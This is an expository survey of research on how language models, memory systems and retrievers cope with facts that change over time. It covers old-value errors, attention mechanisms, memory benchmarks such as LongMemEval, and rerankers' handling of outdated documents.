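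In half of the dialogues, the user remarks near the end that they are still thinking about the old value when comparing options. Qwen2.5-7B answered 84.8 percent of these with an old value, compared with 14.5 percent of the dialogues without such a remark. But someone who is still thinking about visual materials may be having second thoughts, so the old value isn't clearly wrong. The researchers therefore tried other wordings of the same message:

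| Late message | Old value given, Qwen2.5-7B | Old value given, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| User is "still thinking about" the old value | 84.8% | 19.0% |
| Old value was an earlier choice and is no longer current | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Neutral text without the old value | 17.0% | 2.8% |

Most of the original effect came from the ambiguous wording. When the message clearly marked the old value as outdated, Qwen still gave it 8.5 points more often than with neutral text. Its accuracy stayed at about 62 percent because it made fewer errors of other kinds. GPT-4o never gave the old value after such a message.

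A further test measured the effect of position alone. The researchers placed the message marking the old value as outdated either 20 to 32 or 2 to 8 messages before the question, leaving all the updates where they were. Qwen gave an old value in 14.8 percent of cases when this message was distant and 36.7 percent when it was near. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either position.

Clarifying the question does not reliably help. When the researchers asked for the most recent explicit update and added that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates, accuracy on the dialogues with the ambiguous remark rose from 79.7 to 88.7 percent for GPT-4o but fell from 12.3 to 7.3 percent for Qwen.

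Repetition can also sway a model when the second copy adds no evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes prompts with two identical tables from one social media source and a conflicting table from a government source. The extra copy made models more likely to favor the repeated claim. According to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), repetition has less effect when the prompt already contains evidence on both sides. In the same study, models were less likely to abandon an answer when the evidence supporting it came first.

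Results from other experiments differ on whether models use information better at the beginning or the end of a prompt. In *Lost at the End* (2026), models answering questions about images using retrieved passages scored 16 to 26 points higher when the relevant passage came first than when it came last. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models had to go by the most recent of several conflicting sources, and generally did better when that source came later. Gemma models did well in either order. Putting the newest information last is a sensible default for a log of updates, but these results don't support it as a rule for every kind of prompt.

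### The current value is still readable

A model that gives an old value might have lost the current one while processing the text, or might still have it but fail to use it. Guo and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations just before the answer to pick the current value out of 21 possibilities. On dialogues where the model gave an old value, the probes assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached at most 6.4 percent. Across all dialogues, the Qwen probe picked the current value 91.2 percent of the time, while Qwen itself answered correctly only 39 percent of the time.

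The information was therefore present in the model, though slightly harder to read when the model answered incorrectly. As with any probe, success doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

The researchers then looked at attention. At the position that produces the answer, an attention head has a vector called a *query*, and every position up to that point has a vector called a *key*. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets, and the more its content influences the answer. For each head, they calculated what share of its attention to all the values, current and old, went to the old ones. In Qwen, this share averaged 19.4 percentage points higher on old-value errors than on correct answers, a tendency they call *attention drift*.

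Llama's share was only 1.2 points higher on errors, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate comparison against dialogues of equal length with no conflicting update, five models shifted attention toward the old value after an update, even when they went on to answer correctly. This shift is therefore common, but the attention measure separated wrong answers from right ones only in Qwen.

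To find out what causes the errors, Guo and colleagues used activation patching. They took 120 overwriting prompts that Qwen got wrong and gave each a partner in which the earlier assignments went to other variable names. The numbers and their positions stayed the same, but the queried variable was assigned only one value, and Qwen answered correctly. They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one. Each time, they measured how much this closed the gap between the two runs in the current answer's score relative to the old answer's.

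| Component copied from the successful run | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Activations in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Activations in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Query at the final position | 11.2% |

The result for late layers is less informative than it looks, because copying activations close to the output nearly copies the answer itself. The results for the keys are more informative. Making the old assignments' keys match the question less well closed about half the gap, so the model returned old values at least partly because their keys matched too well. Copying the current assignment's key from the successful run made things worse, perhaps because there were no older values in that run and the key didn't need to be distinctive.

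Testing individual attention heads is easier in Pythia-160M, which has only 144. Guo and colleagues identified heads that promoted old values. Removing those heads corrected 38.4 percent of errors on new examples, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7 percent on average.

In the same small model, an answer could also go wrong after the update. In 82 of 121 failures, the model favored the current value right after reading it and switched to the old one only as more text followed. Repairing the update's key fixed 92.8 percent of failures when the question came immediately, but only 8.7 percent when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first.

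### How old values crowd out the current one

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a one-layer model that copies a value from the prompt. The probability of copying each value equals its share of attention. The model computes these shares with *softmax*, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the shares add up to one.

If there are *k* old values and every value has the same score, the current one gets 1/(*k* + 1) of the attention. Now suppose its score is higher than the others by an amount Δ. Its share becomes

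e^Δ / (e^Δ + k).

This reaches one half when e^Δ equals *k*, which means the current value's advantage is ln *k*. The last column of the table shows the results when that advantage stays at 3.

| Old values | Share with equal scores | Advantage needed for half | Share with an advantage of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.69 | 91% |
| 8 | 11% | 2.08 | 72% |
| 64 | 1.5% | 4.16 | 24% |
| 256 | 0.4% | 5.55 | 7% |

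The same advantage that is more than enough against two old values is far too small against 256. Values of other variables also take up attention, but they don't alter the ratio between the current value and the old ones. The current value's share follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of *k*, and the curve is nearly straight in the middle. This resembles the decline that Wang and Sun measured, though other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

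The usual way of encoding position doesn't guarantee that newer values get higher scores, though one would expect a model to learn to score them that way. Many current models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. If two assignments have otherwise identical keys, their scores differ only because of their distances from the question, and the score rises and falls with distance as a sum of cosines.

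In an example from Guo and colleagues, a single cosine repeats every 10 positions. It favors the current value by about six to one when that value is 1 position before the question and an old value is 5 positions before it. Moving both values 5 positions farther from the question reverses the odds, although their order is the same. Real models combine many such cosines and can learn other signals of order, so the example shows only that the current value is not guaranteed to be favored.

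The equal-score case is a simplification, and Qwen's errors don't fit it. If all eight old values had the same score, the most recent old value should account for about one error in eight, but it accounted for 72 of 164. Qwen evidently tracks order to some extent but has trouble separating the last few values. It also doesn't always take several old values together to outweigh the current one. In one influential Pythia head, the strongest old value alone scored slightly higher on average than the current one when the model was wrong.

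*Stick-breaking* attention, an alternative to ordinary attention, starts from the most recent position and works backward, giving each position a fraction of the attention that is left. If that fraction is 90 percent for every assignment of a variable, the latest assignment gets 90 percent however many came before it. *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention* (2024) tested small networks on variables whose values change repeatedly. Networks with this design could handle 192 variable-value pairs, compared with 128 for ordinary attention.

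Another family of models, linear attention, compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) explains that adding a variable's new value to this memory mixes it with the old ones. The delta rule retrieves what is stored for that variable and then writes a correction, which is closer to overwriting.

### Redirecting attention

If the current value is present but gets too little attention, giving it more should help. Guo and colleagues tested this by changing the attention scores in selected heads just before the answer. They added a number β to the scores at the current value's positions and subtracted β at the old values' positions. This multiplies the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old values by e^(2β).

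In the version that worked best, β depends on the prompt. For most of the models, the researchers set a target ratio of e⁴, or about 55 to one, between the current value and the old ones. If a head gives the current value and eight old ones equal scores, the ratio is one to eight, and the method needs a β of about 3 to reach the target. The method doesn't change a head whose ratio is already high enough.

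The table compares this with a simple reminder, a sentence that states the current value before the question. The figures are percent accuracy on 960 dialogues that the researchers had not used to choose the heads.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 93 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
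| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed β | 38 | 69 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fixed β | 41 | 42 | 99 |

With the adjustable β, the models kept at least 98 percent of their originally correct answers. Redirecting attention to random positions had almost no effect, and reversing the direction lowered accuracy. These results are good evidence that attention can control the answer, even in Llama, where the researchers hadn't found that attention drift distinguished errors from correct answers.

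The method has a basic problem as a practical repair, because something must identify the current value before the method can direct attention to it. Guo and colleagues used a program that recognized the fixed phrases and vocabulary of their dialogues, and this program could have answered the question itself. The test dialogues also used the same variables, values and templates as the dialogues used to choose the heads. The unchanged scores are low partly because half of the dialogues contained the ambiguous remark. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

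In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) proposes training a small additional network to recognize outdated entries and reduce the attention they get. The method was right 97 percent of the time with 10 updates, but Xie tried it only on a model with 793,000 parameters, about a ten-thousandth the size of Qwen2.5-7B.

Hiding the whole record that contains an old value can remove information the model still needs. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a record that sets a duration of 12 hours and a later one that changes it to 18 and says to use the earlier unit. If software hides the first record, the model can no longer look up that the unit is hours. In their tests, hiding the old record made all eight models favor the new number more strongly, but six gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit or got it wrong, and others failed to stop after answering.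 Hiding only the old number solved the problem.

In another task, the researchers removed outdated records and had the models process the remaining text again. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions about the current state from 81.8 to 92.8 percent, but lowered its accuracy on questions about the earlier state by much more, from 97 to 41.3 percent.

### Where stronger models still fail

By 2026, the best models could handle long series of simple updates. Guo and colleagues gave five models 36 prompts, each with 256 old identifiers for an item, such as a meeting room or a delivery route, before its current one. GPT-4o, allowed one sentence of reasoning, answered 4 correctly and gave an old identifier for the other 32. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can reason at length before answering, got all 36 right. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34.

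Wang and Sun concluded in 2025 that written reasoning doesn't help with interference, because it improved accuracy in only one of the four pairs of models they compared. This no longer holds for a single attribute with clearly stated updates, but reporting many attributes at once may still be difficult. In the 39-model study, GPT-5 had to give 46 last values and scored only 99 out of about 188 on them.

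Reasoning models also did well when they had to make a decision based on the current state. In 24 scenarios about booking venues or scheduling sessions, requirements changed repeatedly, and some updates withdrew earlier ones. Given the full history, four models each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts. The remaining attempts were unusable for reasons such as wrong formatting or running out of space, and none clearly followed an outdated requirement.

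The same researchers did find a task that strong models often failed. They wrote logs for a warehouse or a software release system with 16 slots, each holding one item. Each log had 2,048 operations. Some were marked as aborted or as belonging to a test environment, and these changed nothing. Each of the others moved the contents of two, three or four slots around in a cycle. The model had to say what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. When the prompt listed the final contents of every slot, both got all 40 right.

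Guo and colleagues treat these as further failures to use the current state, but the task is very different from finding the last of 256 identifiers. The log doesn't list the item now in the slot, so the model has to work it out from a long chain of moves, as with the swaps in the previous section. Of Opus's 22 failures, 13 named an item that had been in the slot before, and in the other 9 it ran out of space before answering. Those 13 answers aren't good evidence that old values distracted it. With only 16 items and so many moves, nearly every item will have been in the slot at some point, so almost any wrong answer would be an old value.

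Opus made a different kind of mistake in one of its failures. It traced the slot's contents backward through the log and got 210 moves right, then picked the wrong slot in a four-slot cycle. It followed that slot through the earlier lines and ended at the wrong item. Small error rates add up over such chains. In a shorter version of the task, with 1,024 lines, the answer depended on 92 operations on average. A model that followed each operation correctly 99.6 percent of the time would get about 69 percent of the answers right, and Opus got 12 of 17, or about 71 percent.

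Some operations in this shorter version took effect only when a later line confirmed them. When the researchers rewrote the logs so that each change appeared at the line where it happened, Opus got 16 of 17 right. With so few logs, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that looking up distant confirmations adds opportunities for mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all four of the long logs that the researchers used to develop the task, but it answered all four correctly once they inserted an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. Notes kept after a conversation ends could serve the same purpose if they record the state correctly.

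## Facts that change over months of conversation

People's addresses, jobs and plans change over the months they use the same assistant. The full record of their conversations can become too long for the prompt, and processing all of it for every question takes a lot of computation. Many assistants therefore rely on a *memory system*, software that stores notes about the user and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. A model with the whole history in its prompt can still make old-value errors, as in the previous section, and notes add more ways for an old value to persist.

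### Writing, retrieving and replacing notes

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the task of answering questions about past conversations into three stages. In *indexing*, the system turns each conversation into stored items, which can be the original messages, summaries or single facts. In *retrieval*, it looks for the items that best match a question. In *reading*, a language model answers from those items.

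Suppose a user says in March that she lives in Bristol, then in September asks for a good plumber in Cardiff "now that we've moved". A memory system should extract the new city from this request, find its note about Bristol and replace it. Mem0, a widely used system, has a language model decide whether to add, update or delete a note. Zep marks outdated facts as invalid but keeps them, according to *TransMem* (2026). Simpler systems store every message and leave the answering model to resolve any conflict.

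The system may never overwrite the old address, Bristol, because the user mentioned the new one only in passing. It may not record the new address, or may file it under a different label. Even if both are stored, it may retrieve Bristol, because "I live in Bristol" resembles "Where do I live?" more closely than a request for a plumber in Cardiff does. And if a summary says that the user has lived in Bristol and Cardiff, without dates, the model can't tell which came last.

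Systems also replace facts they should keep. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes a system that filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health. When the user caught a cold, the system overwrote the allergy entry with the cold.

### The update questions in LongMemEval

LongMemEval is a test of long-term memory with 500 questions, 78 of which are about something that has changed. In one example, a runner gives a personal best of 27:12 over 5 kilometers and months later mentions in passing a new one of 25:50. The assistant must then give the runner's personal best.

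Wu and colleagues had language models propose questions about invented users. Human experts rewrote most of them and kept about 5 percent. For each piece of evidence, a model then played the user in a conversation, with instructions to reveal the fact indirectly. For example, it might ask about car insurance instead of saying it had bought a car. The standard version mixes these conversations with unrelated ones, for a total of about 48 conversations and 115,000 tokens. A short version contains only the conversations with evidence, about two per question.

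The grading is lenient in that an answer mentioning both the old and new times counts as correct, as long as it presents the new one as the update.

In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, on 97 questions of several types, with only three to six conversations per question. ChatGPT running GPT-4o answered 58 percent correctly, compared with 92 percent when GPT-4o had the full conversations in its prompt. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information, while Coze often failed to record facts that users mentioned indirectly. ChatGPT's memory has since improved. Its score on OpenAI's own test of updating outdated information rose from 9.4 percent in 2024 to 75.1 percent in 2026, as cited in *Supersede* (Patel, 2026).

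### Relying on short notes

Patel used the 78 update questions to measure what a model loses when it has only its own notes. After each conversation, the model rewrote its notes, which were limited to 300 characters, and never saw the conversation again. The table gives percent accuracy on the short version of the test.

| Model | Full conversations | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82 | 63 |
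| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 77 |

In one question, the user's friend Rachel has moved to the suburbs. GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel. Losing the fact altogether is a different failure from reporting her old address. Patel doesn't count the two separately and tested only questions about facts that had changed, so the gap may reflect forgetting in general as much as difficulty with updates.

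On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68 percent when the history held about two conversations to 28 percent when it held about 48. The added conversations were unrelated to the question, so the fact had changed no more often than before. Patel then allowed larger notes, of about 7,150 characters, but accuracy was still 28 percent because they corrected four answers and made four others wrong. With so few questions, a moderate benefit from larger notes could easily have gone unnoticed.

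Repeated rewriting may be part of the problem, since a small chance of dropping a fact at each rewrite adds up, as small error rates do in the long warehouse logs.

Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 invented histories of six to eight conversations in which a fact changed, rewarding it whenever its final answer contained the current value. Its accuracy on the real questions rose from 9.0 to 16.7 percent. That is a gain of six questions out of 78 in a single training run, though Patel describes it as closing the gap. By the end of training, the model had nearly mastered the invented histories, so harder ones might have taught it more.

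### Dated records or a sentence of history

An assistant that keeps old values can answer questions such as "Where did I live before?" It can keep each version as a separate dated record, such as "Bristol, March to September" and "Cardiff, from September", or combine them in a single prose note, such as "lives in Cardiff, previously in Bristol".

Spencer compared prose with dated records on invented users. So that he would know the right answers, a program first generated each user's facts and the dates between which they held, and a language model then wrote chats and emails around them. On 27 questions about earlier values, each asked three times, prose led to 79 correct answers out of 81 and dated records led to 72. His best system also answered questions about current values correctly in all 42 attempts.

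Spencer's explanation is that displaying replaced records shows the model outdated values again. This is plausible for questions about the present, but these questions asked for an old value, so the records must have confused the model in some other way, perhaps by making it harder to pick the right version. Spencer doesn't test the explanation separately, and a difference of seven answers over 27 questions is small.

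In his tests, one system kept its notes within a fixed size and discarded the rest, while another stored facts in a graph with no size limit. After three weeks of history, the fixed-size notes scored 81.2 percent and the graph 75.9. After nine weeks, the graph led by 90.4 to 78.4 percent. On questions about the earliest weeks, the fixed-size notes had fallen from 96.3 to 72.2 percent. Unlimited storage alone did not prevent a decline. A third system that kept everything and searched by similarity fell from 88.9 to 70.4 percent on the same questions, because its searches returned newer notes on similar subjects instead of the old ones.

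Accuracy also depended heavily on how well a system had recorded a fact. In the shorter histories, systems missed 24.2 percent of questions about facts they had distorted or left out, compared with 1.6 percent of questions about facts they had recorded properly.

### How deployed systems score

The most widely cited scores come from MemoryAgentBench, which Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. Its fact-updating task uses a long list of numbered statements, some of which contradict earlier ones. The prompt includes the rule that a higher number means a newer fact. On a list of 262,000 tokens, Mem0 answered 18 percent of simple questions correctly, Zep 7 percent, MemGPT 28 percent and MIRIX 14 percent.

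All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 45 percent without any memory system, using as much of the list as fit into its prompt. GPT-5-mini scored 78 percent in the same way. The memory systems therefore did worse than no memory system, but the task doesn't suit them because they are built for conversations. To save money, the researchers also fed Mem0, Zep and MIRIX much larger chunks of text than most of the other systems. In addition, the old statement in each pair is true in the real world and the new one is invented, so the model's parametric memory biases it toward the old value.

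*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) repeated the task with a different model, Qwen3-4B, and added some simpler designs for comparison. The paper's own system, P-Mem, keeps one current value for each attribute and stores the older values behind it. The table shows percentage accuracy on simple questions for lists of three lengths, measured in tokens.

| System | 6,000 | 64,000 | 262,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
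| Mem0 | 36 | 45 | 30 |
| Zep | 15 | 32 | 12 |
| Zep, larger model for writing notes | 77 | 86 | not run |
| All facts, no order given | 71 | 72 | 86 |
| All facts, numbered by arrival | 94 | 94 | 90 |
| P-Mem | 95 | 95 | 88 |

Zep scored low mainly because it failed to store much of the information, not because it handled updates poorly. With the small model, it stored only 110 relations from the 455 statements in the shortest list. With a larger model, it stored 367, and accuracy rose from 15 to 77 percent.

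Numbering the facts made a large difference on the shorter lists. On the shortest, it reduced the share of answers that gave an old value from 37.5 to 6.3 percent. With the facts numbered, P-Mem's more elaborate design brought almost no further improvement on simple questions.

Other recent systems do just as well on short lists. In *TEPA* (2026), a rule that kept the latest value scored 89 percent at 6,000 tokens, compared with 58.3 percent for a store that only added new facts. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports scores of 100 percent for all six of its systems at both 6,000 and 32,000 tokens.

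Questions that combine several facts are still hard. To say where someone's spouse died, a system has to find the current spouse and then that person's current place of death. No system that Hu and colleagues tested got more than 28 percent of these questions right on the longest list, and the four memory systems got 2 or 3 percent. The six systems with perfect scores on simple questions scored 28 to 37 percent at 6,000 tokens and 17 to 19 percent at 32,000. On the shortest list, P-Mem scored 41 percent, compared with 14 percent for the numbered facts, because with P-Mem the model didn't have to work out the current value again at every step.

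### Letting the model or the date decide

A memory system can have a language model work out which of two values is newer, or it can compare their recorded dates. Qin and Lu compared the two approaches using a household object that moved up to eight times while four other objects also moved. The model had to say where the first object was now. In all but the last column below, the system retrieved or selected the relevant reports and the model worked out the answer from them. In the last column, the system had replaced the object's stored location each time a report arrived. The figures are percent correct.

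| Moves | Reports sorted by similarity | Same, with arrival numbers | Reports in order of arrival | Replaced on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 73 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 43 | 80 | 99 | 100 |
| 8 | 25 | 64 | 94 | 100 |

Retrieval almost always put the reports about the right object in the prompt, but the model failed to work out their order, even when it had arrival numbers to sort by. When the software sorted the reports, the model rarely made a mistake.

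Two other studies had similar results. *MemTxn* (2026) used chronology to choose which version of a fact to give the model, and reduced answers with an old value by 16 to 38 percentage points on the MemoryAgentBench task. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* cites an experiment by Reddy and Challaram in which a rule of always choosing the highest number outperformed the model's judgment by 10.8 points.

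However, dates don't show whether two notes concern the same attribute. A model usually has to decide that, and in ordinary conversation this is the harder part. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model whether a new note duplicates an old one, adds detail to it, contradicts it or is unrelated, but the method uses this prompt only as a fallback.

For LongMemEval, Qin and Lu's system retrieves messages and asks a model whether any two give different values for the attribute in question. If they do, the software drops the one with the earlier date. On the standard version of the 78 update questions, this reduced the share of answers that gave an old value from 23.6 to 10.9 percent. Overall accuracy also fell, from 69.2 to 65.4 percent, because the system sometimes dropped messages the model needed.

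On all 500 questions the damage was greater, with accuracy falling from 52.6 to 45.6 percent. If someone asks how many films they have watched, the system treats each film as a replacement for the previous one and discards films it should count. When a larger model decided from the question alone whether to drop anything, accuracy rose back to 51.8 percent and most of the benefit for changed facts remained.

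Replacing old values as new ones arrived worked perfectly for the household objects but did worse on these conversations. It answered 52.6 percent of the update questions correctly and gave an old value in 33.3 percent of the cases where Qin and Lu could check for one. In one history, an amount changed from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about owning a home, and the system recorded neither figure. A larger model recorded both, but even then the system often stored old and new values under different labels, so the new values didn't replace the old ones.

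The order in which messages arrive also may not match the order in which the facts in them became true. If the user in Cardiff mentions in December that she lived in Leeds as a student, a system that always uses the latest message could record Leeds as her current home. Qin and Lu leave such late reports for future work.

Mistaken updates are a good reason to keep old values. Suppose a client's budget goes from $30,000 to $50,000, and a week later the user says the increase was an error. A system that has overwritten the first figure can't restore it. In Qin and Lu's tests of such retractions, P-Mem recovered the earlier value every time, and a version of it that deleted old values never did. Zep kept the earlier value but couldn't recover it either, because it had no operation for making an invalid fact valid again.

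### Conclusions that depended on the old fact

When a user moves, replacing her old address doesn't update other facts that depended on it. The assistant may have noted that she can walk to work and that she has a dentist nearby. The move casts doubt on both notes, but the assistant has no newer information to replace them. If she has since said that she is keeping her dentist in Bristol, the assistant should keep that dentist on record but no longer describe the practice as nearby.

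Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) test this kind of reasoning in *RECON*, with 1,604 questions about 24 invented criminal, medical and financial cases. Each case file is 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. In one type of question, a piece of evidence turns out to be invalid, for example because a sample was contaminated, and the model must work out which conclusions no longer hold and which are still supported by other evidence.

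The best model with the written case file in its prompt got 18.2 percent of these questions entirely right. When the researchers replaced the file with a graph of what depended on what, the best result was 81.8 percent, so most of the difficulty was in extracting the dependencies from the text. Memory systems did better than models with the full file. With partial credit, the commercial system Supermemory scored 0.71 out of 1, and the best model with the full file scored 0.36.

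Across all six question types, no system without the graph got more than 22.4 percent right, and the best result with the graph was 54.6 percent. Even when ordinary retrieval systems found every relevant entry, they answered only 20.6 percent of questions correctly. People found the questions hard too. On a sample of 60 questions, three students were given the relevant entries and some misleading ones, and their majority answer was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 46.7 percent for GPT-5.1 on the same material.

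## An older and a newer document side by side

A memory system can replace its note about a user's old address because it controls its own notes. Nobody has that control over the web, where an article naming the old officeholder usually stays online after newer articles name the successor. A model that answers from search results will therefore often retrieve both.

### Questions from edited Wikipedia pages

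In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm the older page does. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences that editors had changed. Most edits don't change a fact, so the researchers filtered the roughly 3.7 million edited sentences. Simple rules removed three quarters, such as those with only a spelling correction, and a small classifier removed most of the rest. For each remaining sentence, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a question whose answer differs between the old and new versions.

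After automatic checks, 96,124 questions remained. One is who currently serves as Master of the Horse, a post in the British royal household. The answer is Lord de Mauley in the June copy of the page and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy. A few are questions nobody would ask, such as which opponent Jamaica's football team had last played when an editor updated the players' statistics.

The researchers tested models on 10,000 of these questions (1,000 for GPT-4o). The prompt gave the current date and the date each document was last modified, and asked for an up-to-date answer. Models could also reply "Unsure". The table compares two sets of three passages. One contains the current passage and two irrelevant ones, and the other contains the current passage, an outdated one and an irrelevant one. The figures are percentages, and the remaining replies were "Unsure".

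| Model | Correct, none outdated | Correct, one outdated | Wrong, none outdated | Wrong, one outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 78 | 4 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93 | 81 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89 | 67 | 5 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77 | 54 | 4 | 20 |

Ouyang and colleagues don't count how many of the wrong answers were the outdated one. Since nothing else changed between the two sets, the outdated answer probably accounts for most of the increase of about 10 to 16 percentage points. These are real facts, so a model's memory may also support the old answer.

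When the prompt contained an outdated passage and an irrelevant one but no current one, the three open models gave wrong answers 71 to 83 percent of the time. Without any documents, they mostly output "Unsure". But a model given only an old version of a page has no way to detect later changes, so these errors are mainly a failure of the search.

It isn't possible to tell how much the timestamps and the instruction helped, because every run with documents used them. They clearly weren't enough. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, accuracy depended heavily on which came first:

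| Model | Correct, newer passage first | Correct, newer passage last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 |

A model that relied on the timestamps would do equally well whatever order the passages came in. Sorting them by date can help, but whether oldest first or newest first works better depends on the model.

The researchers also showed models each answer with the documents and asked whether that answer was the most current one. Llama-3.1-70B got 93 percent of questions right when it judged both answers correctly, and 25 percent when it misjudged both. Misjudging which passage was current may have caused the wrong answers, but misreading the same passage could also have caused both mistakes.

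### Why a search returns both versions

Many search systems use an *embedding model*, which turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers. The system then returns the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a company policy that changes a deadline from 30 days to 60. If an employee asks how long they have, both versions match the question almost equally well, because it mentions neither number and the similarity score doesn't depend on which version is in force.

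Sometimes a page about the wrong version matches a question better than a page about the right one. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the default value of a setting called "bias" in version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch. The setting first appeared in version 2.1, so the right answer is that it doesn't exist in 2.0. But pages for later versions describe the setting, so they match the question more closely, and the page for version 2.0 ranked last of seven.

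Keyword search has the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues built a keyword search engine that held old and new copies of each page. The current version appeared among the first five results for 87 percent of questions, and an outdated version appeared there for 88 percent.

### Ranking when facts change

Search systems often add a second step: a slower model called a *reranker* reads the question together with each candidate passage and sorts the passages. Unlike a similarity score, a reranker could compare dates. In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well rerankers do this. They took dated facts from the database Wikidata, such as which clubs a footballer has played for, and found Wikipedia revisions that stated the old and new values.

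Each of the 3,658 questions comes with one passage that gives the current answer and fifty that don't. Some of the fifty are outdated. Others come from the current revision but from sections that don't answer the question, so a reranker can't succeed just by picking the newest text. The questions and passages have timestamps.

The main measure is *mean average precision*. When only one passage is right, a reranker gets 100 for placing it first, 50 for second, 33 for third and so on. The final score is the average over all questions. Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored 66.3 when the question explicitly asked for, say, a club's most recent head coach, and 58.5 when the question only used the present tense, as people normally do.

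Of the passages that the 19 rerankers wrongly placed above the right one, 84 to 98 percent were outdated. An and colleagues conclude that rerankers are strongly biased toward older documents with more relevant detail. However, if most of the fifty wrong candidate passages were outdated, a reranker that ignored dates would produce a similar figure. The result shows that rerankers often fail to use the timestamps, but not that they prefer old text.

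The researchers then tried to improve the instruction that Qwen3-Reranker-8B receives with each question. They used a language model to analyze the ranking errors, critique the instruction and write new versions, sometimes by merging two with different strengths. They scored each version on questions about changing facts and on a separate set of questions with stable answers. They gave the passages in the second set random timestamps, so paying attention to dates could only harm the ranking. They kept the versions that no other version beat on both sets.

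| Method | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| New instruction, best on changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| New instruction, more balanced | 77.7 | 61.0 |
| Extra training on both kinds of question | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Worked examples in the prompt (FreshPrompt) | 57.6 | 61.4 |
| Score for recency added to score for relevance (TempRALM) | 77.8 | 40.3 |

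The instruction that did best on changing facts raised the score on them by 16.8 points and lowered the score on stable facts by 1.5. The balanced instruction kept most of the gain without lowering the score on stable facts, so it looks like the better choice for a general search system. TempRALM did about as well on changing facts but lost a third of its score on stable ones, because it rewards recency even when dates are irrelevant. Instructions depend on a capable reranker, though. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best instruction raised the score on changing facts only from 15.5 to 22.3.

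To explain the gain, An and colleagues measured attention in the reranker's last layer, at the position just before it outputs its judgment. The share of attention on the document's timestamp was 31.7 percent with the original instruction and 33.4 percent with the new one. They take this as evidence that the new instruction works by directing attention to dates. But the increase is very small. They also didn't test whether altering the attention changes the ranking, so the increase may be a side effect.

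### Favoring whatever looks newer

A reranker can also give dates too much weight. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* by adding made-up publication dates to passages from two standard search tests with 129 questions in total. Seven models first sorted 100 undated passages for each question by relevance. The researchers then dated the passages one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models sort them again. A model that ignored the dates would keep the same order, and one that sorted only by date would reverse it.

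The average date of the top ten passages moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the test, and one passage moved 95 places. The date shifts are modest, since reversing the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer.

In a second experiment, four models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025 and had the models choose again. On average, Qwen2.5-72B reversed 8.9 percent of its choices and Llama-3-8B reversed 25.2 percent. Larger models were generally less affected in both experiments.

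The design probably exaggerates the effect. The top ten passages started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would make the top of the list newer and the bottom older. Adding a line of text to every passage may by itself cause some reshuffling and flip a close choice between two equally relevant passages. The study doesn't include a run with the same date on every passage, which would have shown how much of the movement had nothing to do with recency.

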